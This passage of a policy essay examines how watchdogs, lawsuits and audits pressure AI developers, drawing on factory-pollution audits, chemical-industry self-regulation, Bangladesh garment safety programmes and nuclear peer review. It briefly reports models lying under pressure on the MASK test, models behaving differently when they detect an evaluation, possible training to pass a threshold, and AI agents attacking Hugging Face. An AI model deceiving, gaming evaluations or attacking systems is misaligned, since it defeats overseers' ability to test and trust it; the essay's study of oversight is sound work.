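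Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3, which it released together with its safety results. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised the earlier delay, noted this but was still disappointed that Google did not name the outside testers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes what outsiders found when they tested whether the model could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but identifies them only as "third party evaluator(s)". In a December post about its partnership with the British institute, Google DeepMind (2025) again named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, this time as testers of models including Gemini 3.

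Both the letter and new laws may have contributed to this improvement. European duties for new general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law was due to take effect the following January. Google's Gemini 3 report refers to "systemic risk", the European AI Act's term for the most serious dangers.

### xAI's deadline, and its limit on lying

In a draft safety framework dated 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) left its thresholds as placeholders such as "X%" and promised an updated version within three months. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, pointed out in May that xAI had missed its deadline. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) gives that deadline as 10 May. Three months from the draft's date would be 20 May, but xAI missed that too.

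The publicity had no quick effect. In July, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without the usual safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI published the finished framework on 20 August. It allows a model to be released only if the model lies less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie (xAI, 2025).

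xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) six days later. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the model scored 71.9 per cent on MASK. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, spotted the breach of xAI's safety policy, and Drew reported it in The Information in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

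xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Its February draft had allowed that the benefits of a particular kind of release might outweigh the risk shown by one benchmark, so xAI may have thought it had left itself room. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that carries out tasks on its own.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just under the limit. xAI may have trained it to pass because people were now watching the score, or the model might have passed anyway. Either way, the watchdogs achieved less than it seems, because the score may be a poor guide to catastrophic risk, and a company could easily meet the limit and still release a dangerous model. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause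 a catastrophe.

Legal deadlines explain xAI's frameworks at least as well as the Midas Project's complaint does. xAI published its August framework just after the European duties began and replaced it on 31 December 2025, the day before California's law took effect (xAI, 2025). The complaint preceded both frameworks, but it had been public for three months before xAI did what the group asked.

### OpenAI's restructuring

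OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its non-profit board later controlled the business that sells its models. In December 2024 the company proposed ending the non-profit's control of that business and turning it into a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated social purpose.

Members of the public usually can't sue to enforce an American charity's purpose, but state attorneys general can, so the opponents appealed to them. Dozens of Californian nonprofits asked their attorney general to intervene, and a separate group that included former OpenAI employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

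The restructuring went ahead that October with conditions, including that a safety committee of the non-profit keep the power to halt a model's release. At the time, the non-profit and the company had almost the same board members, so the committee's independence was open to doubt.

This is probably the strongest case of outside challenge changing an AI company's course, because the change went against OpenAI's commercial interest. Investors wanted a conventional company, and public relations alone would hardly explain why OpenAI kept a charity in charge. But the coalition worked through officials with legal power, who might have objected anyway. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, was also suing to stop the conversion, and his suit had reached trial by June 2026 (Hiscott, 2026). OpenAI also got much of what it wanted, including the removal of a cap on investors' returns.

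### When employees organise

Employees have leverage that campaigners lack, since an AI company can't easily replace a few hundred skilled researchers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, which helped to bring him back. But they used this power to defeat the board, which was meant to oversee the company. Many owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed, so organised employees won't always favour more caution.

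Former employees and journalists helped to change OpenAI's conduct in a smaller matter, without needing a campaign group. In May 2024 journalists revealed, using information from former staff, that departing employees had to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was the only assessed company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after this coverage.

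In July 2026, two months before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It is unclear whether the letter influenced his call, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month, which gave anyone running an AI company a separate reason to reconsider its speed.

### Money, skill and secrets

Most groups have little money for this work. Ibison cites the European AI and Society Fund as an example of better funding abroad than in Britain. Its 14 partners support more than 40 organisations with a little over €8 million, an average of roughly €200,000 each. METR, which does not campaign, has raised far more.

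Some funders admit that they prefer safer causes. Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, writes in a foreword to the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) that his field too often backs literacy campaigns and conferences, and is slower to support independent oversight and institutions willing to challenge governments, companies and funders.

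Industry can spend much more on politics than outside groups can. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. A legislator who sponsors a bill at a campaign's urging may therefore face a well-funded opponent at the next election. There is also commercial pressure inside companies, which a few critical articles do little to offset. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, on "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

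Some complaints take more technical skill than others. Anyone could see that Google had published no model card. But finding OpenAI's acknowledgment that its measures might not appear to meet its own framework meant reading to page 29 of its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyber risk, and The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that rating. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was clear. Nobody had the job of deciding whose reading was right before OpenAI released the model.

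Other disputes depend on facts that only the company knows. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode that gives Gemini longer to reason. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance, so The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also run more safety tests.

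A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean the public had used an unannounced model for seven days. This is plausible, but longer reasoning alone can raise a score, and Google could have used more than one version. An evaluator with access to Google's systems could probably find out quickly.

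### Subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, demanding documents as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which had supported California's AI safety bill, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home. He said OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, politicians and former employees his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

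Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the case by filing a brief. He said this raised reasonable questions about who was funding OpenAI's critics and whether Musk was coordinating them. He also said such demands were a normal part of litigation. Calvin and Johnston both denied that Musk funded their groups.

OpenAI was entitled to investigate whether a competitor had organised a campaign against it. But it could have learned most of that from funding records, and messages with legislators about a state bill had little obvious bearing on OpenAI's corporate structure. Whatever OpenAI intended, such a demand is a far greater burden on a group with a handful of staff than on OpenAI. It may also discourage employees from contacting watchdogs, since the company might later obtain their messages, and watchdogs rely on employees for facts they can't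 find in public documents.

### Whom the groups speak for

PauseAI could claim support for its letter from elected politicians in more than ten parties, but that support was fairly thin. Of the signatories it lists, 14 were among the 650 members of the House of Commons, about a third were unelected members of the House of Lords, and most of the others belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Still, this is more support from elected politicians than most watchdogs can claim. A group can read safety frameworks without having any members, and most people can't vote it out if it misjudges their interests.

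Kwon's question about funding is fair to ask of any group. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and now owns xAI, one of the companies the institute grades. Its harsh comments on xAI suggest that the gift did not buy leniency. Coefficient Giving, whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, pays for much of the work on catastrophic risk. Anthropic also gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. A company can have honest reasons for wanting stricter rules, but voters may reasonably wonder whether those rules will suit it better than its competitors.

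Former AI company employees also work in outside groups. WIRED reports that two former OpenAI employees, Adler and Page Hedley, founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that presses developers to improve their safety practices and relies on private donors. Former employees know what to look for, which partly makes up for the lack of access. But they may share their former colleagues' assumptions about which dangers matter most, as critics say of METR.

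Campaigners worried about catastrophe can often agree on disclosure with those worried about present harms. PauseAI warned in its letter that AI might cause human extinction, and Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner, signed it and asked who had tested the model and when. They are more likely to disagree about what the testers should look for, since the British institute concentrates on public safety and national security. Adams and colleagues rate 135 governments on whether they protect people from AI's harms, and find that only 39 protect workers. They complain that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and neglect harm to people.

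xAI's record shows why the choice of harm matters. When The Midas Project pointed out the missed deadline in May 2025, reporters had already found that Grok would undress women in photographs on request. xAI's August framework concentrated on misuse that could kill more than a hundred people or do over $1 billion of damage, and on loss of control. A watchdog could have checked every threshold in it and missed the abuse of these women. In January 2026, after users flooded X with sexualised images of women and children made with Grok, regulators in several countries opened investigations, and X restricted the feature within weeks. Identifiable victims and existing laws moved the company faster than criticism of its framework had.

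### What each method can do

| Method | What a group needs | What it can get | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Supporters, and a complaint that a busy politician can understand | A public answer, or a regulator's attention | The company can deny the charge and wait |
| Scorecard or tracker | Published documents and patience | A dated record of broken or altered promises | It rewards good paperwork and can't see private conduct |
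| Lawsuit, or a petition to an attorney general | Lawyers, and a law that the company may have broken | Documents and binding conditions | It is slow and expensive, and exposes the group to legal demands |
| Technical critique | Expertise, and preferably access | Evidence that a test or threshold is inadequate | Few people can judge it, and the company need not reply |

A tracker can also find things that neither a campaign nor a court would easily catch. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than Anthropic's main safety policy, which remained voluntary, so a court couldn't enforce the company's more demanding promises. Campaigners had no missing document to point to, and Gallagher does not accuse Anthropic of breaking the law.

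Fung and Wright doubted that groups built for conflict could easily learn to solve problems with their opponents, and few of these groups have tried to combine every method. Instead, they have passed material to one another. AI Lab Watch could read a model card closely but had little power to make xAI answer, and The Information gave AI Lab Watch's finding a wider audience. WIRED reports that after Musk's SpaceX bought xAI and prepared to sell shares to the public, Guidelight, Encode, The Midas Project and another nonprofit wrote a letter arguing that xAI's safety record could complicate how investors saw the combined company. Investors have no particular duty to care about catastrophic risk, but they do care about lawsuits and bans, and a company trying to sell them shares would find their questions awkward to ignore.

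## What factory inspections show about outside control

Two practical questions in the debate over AI oversight are who should choose and pay the inspector, and whether the people at risk need a say in the inspections. AI is too new for there to be much data on either. There is more data on factories, because researchers can measure a plant's pollution and engineers can see whether anyone has repaired a wall.

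### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paying inspectors comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required many heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

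But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant (the most common kind in the study) cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. Plants could shop around for a favourable report, so auditors gained business by being known as lenient.

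The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups probably came from the reform.

The reform had four parts.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
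- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

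The engineers also repeated readings at some plants outside the reform, to see how auditors behaved when the plant paid them. Those auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the engineers'. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

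Across all pollutants, auditors working for the plants they inspected falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings. The reform cut false passes by about 80 per cent.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many of them were still over the limit afterwards.

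This pattern fits how the regulator punished plants. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power more than 70 per cent of the time. It did so less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant was slightly over the limit. An honest report was therefore less risky for a plant slightly over the limit than for one far above it.

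### Independent, but not hostile

The reform made the auditors independent of the plants but not adversarial. They came from the same certified firms as before, and no campaign group or neighbour helped choose them. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm tended to report more pollution at plants in the reformed system than at plants that paid it directly, so the auditors' attitude to industry can't explain the difference.

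Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four parts. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests this part mattered, although something else may have changed at the same time. They doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor could have taken the money and kept inventing numbers. They also warn that the effect might fade if auditors eventually colluded with the engineers who checked them.

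The experiment also didn't include auditors chosen by opponents, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse. It does show that outside auditors can become much more honest without becoming hostile. But the law required those audits, and the regulator could shut a plant down. Industry had gone to court to end the scheme and lost. An AI developer can decline a voluntary audit it dislikes.

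### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry relied much more on trust. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's main trade association started Responsible Care in 1989 and made every member join. In *Policing Pollution*, a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, Gunningham (1994) says the programme aimed to reduce accidents and pollution, build the industry's credibility and involve the community in decisions.

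In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no pollution limits. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the trade association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. A member of its board described this as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies' safety frameworks have a similar design.

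King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American plants must report their emissions. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996.

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in that period, so a member could truthfully have claimed great progress. But relative to others in their line of business, members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the industry as a whole improved faster than before, while members improved no faster than they had in the late 1980s. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, by drawing critics' attention to them.

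### Who chooses to join

A simple comparison of members with non-members can mislead because companies chose whether to join, a problem called selection bias. King and Lenox found that firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. If their plants were also harder to clean up, these firms would have improved slowly with or without the programme, and the comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. If companies joined because they already planned to cut pollution, the comparison would make it look better than it was.

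King and Lenox tried to deal with this by also comparing each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms. The gap between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But this comparison could detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. They concluded that the programme had probably not helped, and were more cautious about saying it had done harm.

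Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used a different method in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They looked for an instrumental variable, something that would push a company to join but would not directly change pollution at the plant they were studying.

Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Membership also covers its plant in Louisiana, but the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up that plant. If companies join for reasons like this and their other plants still pollute as much as similar plants elsewhere, the programme probably isn't reducing pollution.

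The method assumes that Dow doesn't carry cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana. If it does, the Louisiana plant could improve for reasons unrelated to membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used statistical tests to check the assumption, but such tests can't prove it.

An early draft of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership brought no average reduction in pollution for a plant of a given size. In some versions of the analysis, members' plants emitted 7 to 9 per cent more air pollution than equivalent plants. The published version, with 3,278 plants, put the average increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of progress. The estimates depend on the sample and the method, but neither version shows members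 doing better.

### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable result in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely. They again had to account for selection, and used regulatory pressure over pollution as their instrument. Such pressure might lead a company to join, but they assumed it would not otherwise affect whether a plant had an accident.

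One possible explanation for the different results is who is harmed. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the American chemical industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its staff. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, and nobody may ever trace an illness to a particular plant. A company may therefore welcome advice on preventing explosions and do little with advice on emissions. This fits the results, but the studies don't establish it, and estimates of how often serious accidents happen are less certain because such accidents are rare.

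Companies may also have gained from Responsible Care without changing anything at their plants. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after the industry's crisis, and less after the industry set up a body to regulate itself. The programme may have reassured outsiders that one company's accident was little evidence of danger at the others. That reassurance is useful if the other companies are in fact safer, but otherwise it protects them from pressure they ought to feel.

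### When outsiders certified the members

The industry responded to these criticisms by bringing in outsiders. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, members had to get third-party certification for Responsible Care itself.

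Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after this change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, especially the one on accidents.

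These results may differ from the ones in Gujarat because the outsiders were doing different jobs. Auditors in Gujarat measured pollution against a legal limit and reported to a regulator, and the reform stopped plants from choosing them. Certifiers of a management system presumably spent more of their time on procedures. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor directly, so the chemical companies probably chose their certifiers. The White House Accord resembles Responsible Care on both points.

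King and Lenox thought a programme like this might need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", including regulators, independent certifiers, journalists and campaign groups. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes use the power of non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and also need impartial checks. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. These views are broadly in line with Short and Toffel's finding that close inspection made factories more likely to keep their promises, though neither King nor Lenox had compared the effects of campaigners and regulators.

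Responsible Care did give the public a small role through a Public Advisory Panel. The industry abolished the panel in 2000, according to *Environmental Ethics*, a personal essay by a critic of self-regulation. It ended the panel's successor in 2006. A panel that the industry can abolish is much weaker than the legal rights Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

### Two safety programmes in Bangladesh

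On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Large cracks had appeared the day before. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but factory managers told their workers to come in. Auditors for Western buyers' schemes had visited some of the factories earlier, but their job didn't include checking whether the building was structurally sound.

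Unions and labour rights groups had been asking clothing companies to sign a binding safety agreement since 2011. Only two had agreed before the collapse, but within weeks dozens signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh (the Bangladesh Accord, unrelated to the White House one). Some large American companies, including Walmart and Gap, objected to the legal liability it carried and set up their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

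Both programmes hired qualified engineers to inspect factories for fire, electrical and structural dangers, and both could stop member companies from buying from a factory that refused to make repairs. They differed mainly in the power they gave workers' representatives. The repair figures are the programmes' own, rounded, and date from 2018, when both five-year terms ended.

| | Bangladesh Accord | Alliance |
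|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 companies, mostly European, and several unions | Nearly 30 companies, mostly North American |
| Who ran it | Companies and unions in equal numbers, with a chair from the International Labour Organization | A board of company representatives and outside members; no union signed |
| Could unions enforce it? | Yes, through binding arbitration | No |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | About 700 |
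| Repairs completed | About 85 per cent of the problems found in the first inspections | About 93 per cent of required repairs |
| Factories that had finished their original repair plans | About 150 | More than 400 |

The company-led programme did better on these figures, but the two programmes counted different things. The Alliance had also suspended more than 170 factories, and a programme's completion rate rises if it stops counting the slowest factories. In 2016, four labour rights groups compared published reports on 175 factories that supplied the Alliance's members and concluded that the Alliance had rated many as on track when important repairs were long overdue. The groups were hardly neutral, since all four had signed the Bangladesh Accord as witnesses. They could make the comparison only because the Accord published detailed reports on each factory.

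Even if both programmes had counted in the same way, comparing them wouldn't be an experiment, because nobody assigned factories to them at random. A factory's programme depended on who bought its clothes, and a factory with rich customers and large orders could presumably afford repairs more easily. The programmes also overlapped. Several hundred factories supplied members of both, and at many of these the Alliance relied on the Bangladesh Accord's inspections. The two had also agreed on common technical standards, so some of the Alliance's repairs may be partly due to the union-backed Accord.

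The comparison also does not show how a company-led programme would perform without a rival. The Alliance's members knew that unions, journalists and campaigners would compare them with the companies that had signed the stronger agreement, and they had just seen how a factory collapse could damage their reputations. The figures are good evidence that companies can get many buildings repaired without giving unions a role in governing the programme, but poor evidence that they would do so without outside pressure.

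The effect of the unions' legal power is easier to see. In 2016 two global union federations brought arbitration cases against two clothing companies, accusing them of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time and failing to help pay for the repairs. Both companies settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. No Bangladeshi or Western law had required the companies to promise any of this, but the unions could enforce the promise because the companies had signed a contract with them.

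An AI developer could sign a similar contract with a public interest group. The clothing companies signed theirs after more than 1,100 people died.

### What an AI auditor could borrow

The payment arrangement would be the simplest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Developers could pay into a pool, and a third party could choose the auditors and set their fees. The Illinois audit law instead leaves each developer to hire its own auditor. METR already takes no payment for its evaluations, so the change would matter most for commercial auditors. A law or contract would have to stop developers from refusing the auditor assigned to them.

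Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and a bad match between auditor and plant probably did little damage, because any competent firm could sample waste water. Only a few organisations can evaluate an advanced AI model, and they specialise in different dangers and need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit fields in which an auditor has to do a lot of work to understand a client.

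A second team could repeat some of an AI auditor's work. It could run the same cyberattack test on the same version of a model, or check the company's records to confirm that a test took place when the company said it did. The experiment's accuracy bonus would work less well for AI audits. Two laboratories that sample the same pipe should get similar numbers, so disagreement suggests that one of them has made a mistake or lied. If one team of AI evaluators finds a dangerous ability and another doesn't, the first team may just have tried harder, and a bonus for agreement would penalise it for the discovery.

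The harder problem is that nobody can measure the risk of a new model. Gujarat's auditors compared each reading with a legal limit, and engineers in Bangladesh could go back and check whether a factory had installed a fire door. An AI auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests and fixed the faults it found, but cannot tell from this how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and said that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others. With that data, they could see that members were improving slowly. A voluntary AI safety programme could fail in the same way for years before anyone had the data to notice.

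Advance notice can make both factory inspections and AI evaluations less reliable. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day, which is one reason to send engineers unannounced. AI companies can also prepare for an evaluation, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A surprise visit to the company would not stop models from doing this. Records of what the model did in ordinary use would help more, but the company controls those records.

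The case for giving affected people a say in oversight is also different for AI. Garment workers had much at stake and knew things that an inspector might miss, such as which exits managers locked after the inspector left. The Bangladesh Accord gave them a way to complain and protected their right to refuse unsafe work. Most people whom an AI catastrophe might harm don't know what happens inside a developer. The developer's own staff are in the position of the workers who saw the cracks at Rana Plaza. A programme modelled on the Accord would let them take a warning straight to the inspector without risking their jobs.

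## When cooperation has worked without campaigning groups: nuclear power and aviation

Responsible Care relied on trust and got poor results, but similar arrangements in two other dangerous industries seem to have worked much better. American nuclear utilities inspect one another and keep the results private. Pilots who break a rule by mistake can report themselves and often avoid a penalty. Campaign groups have no formal role in either arrangement. If both made people safer, they are the best evidence that cooperation can work without organised opponents.

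### Utilities that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than a hundred interviews to explain how INPO changed the utilities. Officials recalled that each utility had behaved like an island before the accident. Afterwards the utilities realised that an accident at one plant could damage all of them, so each had a stake in how the worst of the others ran its reactors.

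The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies, relying partly on Rees. It found that an inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. Of the 20 or so inspectors, a third were permanent INPO staff and a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years. The rest worked at other utilities and joined for that inspection only. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

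INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of the 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, and one former executive likened this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

Utilities had a financial reason, as well as fear of embarrassment, to seek good grades from INPO. They insured their plants through a mutual company, which considered the grades and charged badly rated sites more. No utility had left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight and would probably have put its insurance at risk.

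Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) concluded that INPO worked because of chief executives and tough private reviews, rather than federal authority, penalties or public embarrassment. One utility's chairman said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal plants. However, INPO's most famous success suggests that private pressure is less effective than this account implies.

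### What closed Peach Bottom

In the 1980s, the Philadelphia Electric Company ran Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote a history of the plant's troubles for the company's board, and Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded it to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found Peach Bottom's performance declining and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade, a 5. Pate told him that standards were "unacceptably low", sent another letter when managers became defensive, and went to Philadelphia to see him. In late 1986 the grade rose to a 4. Nobody shut the plant down when it got the 5, although the oil spill commission reported that this grade triggers a shutdown.

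On 24 March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room, according to its notice to other plants. A week later it ordered the plant to close. The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order, but Pate himself gives a different account. He says the company had hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional, and that they "blew the whistle" to the NRC after reporting what they saw to management without result. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, also traces the order to information the NRC received that month and then checked.

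In interviews after the shutdown, witnesses described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights. One said that everyone in the control room had been asleep at the same time.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. The company blamed the operators, but Pate told its board that headquarters was really at fault and that the recovery plan wouldn't fix the problem. When the company refused to let INPO read the interviews, Pate telephoned and argued until it agreed. He then asked the company to send his findings to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989, after a $1.25 million fine that Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) called the largest in the NRC's history.

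Two years of private warnings from capable peers did not change a defensive management. A regulator with the power to close the plant acted within a week, on evidence from contractors. INPO's criticism carried more weight when the company needed the NRC's permission to sell electricity from the plant again.

### The regulator and the public in the background

*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, notes that INPO has no legal authority over utilities. The NRC stationed its own inspectors at the plants and told them to read INPO's reports there. It also required utilities to report significant events, such as shutdowns, and made the utilities' reports public. INPO's secret reports therefore supplemented a public record.

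The secrecy still kept some safety warnings from the public. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. GAO wanted the NRC to publish the notices anyway. INPO argued that if its reports became public, utilities would be less open with inspectors and would aim to meet the legal minimum rather than to excel. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for access to some of INPO's reports, but a federal court ruled against it in 1990.

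So campaigners had no access to INPO's work, but they and a frightened public may have given utilities a reason to take it seriously. The oil spill commission thought the nuclear and aviation industries improved safety mainly because neither the public nor the government would tolerate many accidents. It noted that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the nuclear industry from expanding for three decades. Nobody can say how much of that reaction came from organised groups and how much from the accident itself.

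Some groups never accepted the arrangement. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the industry could not regulate itself and that the NRC lacked either the resources or the commitment to do the job. But Frances Beinecke, who ran the Natural Resources Defense Council and sat on the oil spill commission, wanted oil companies to create a similar institute. She says in KUNC's *Panel Spreads Blame for BP Oil Rig Explosion* (2011) that companies are "the ones with the expertise". The commission wanted such an institute in addition to stronger government oversight.

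American reactors became more reliable and had fewer emergency shutdowns after 1979, but it's hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO. Every utility with a reactor belonged to it, so, unlike with Responsible Care, there are no non-members to compare. Utilities also had their own reason to improve, since they earn more when their reactors run without interruption. Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear and financial regulation, treat INPO as one of several reasons for the industry's relative success.

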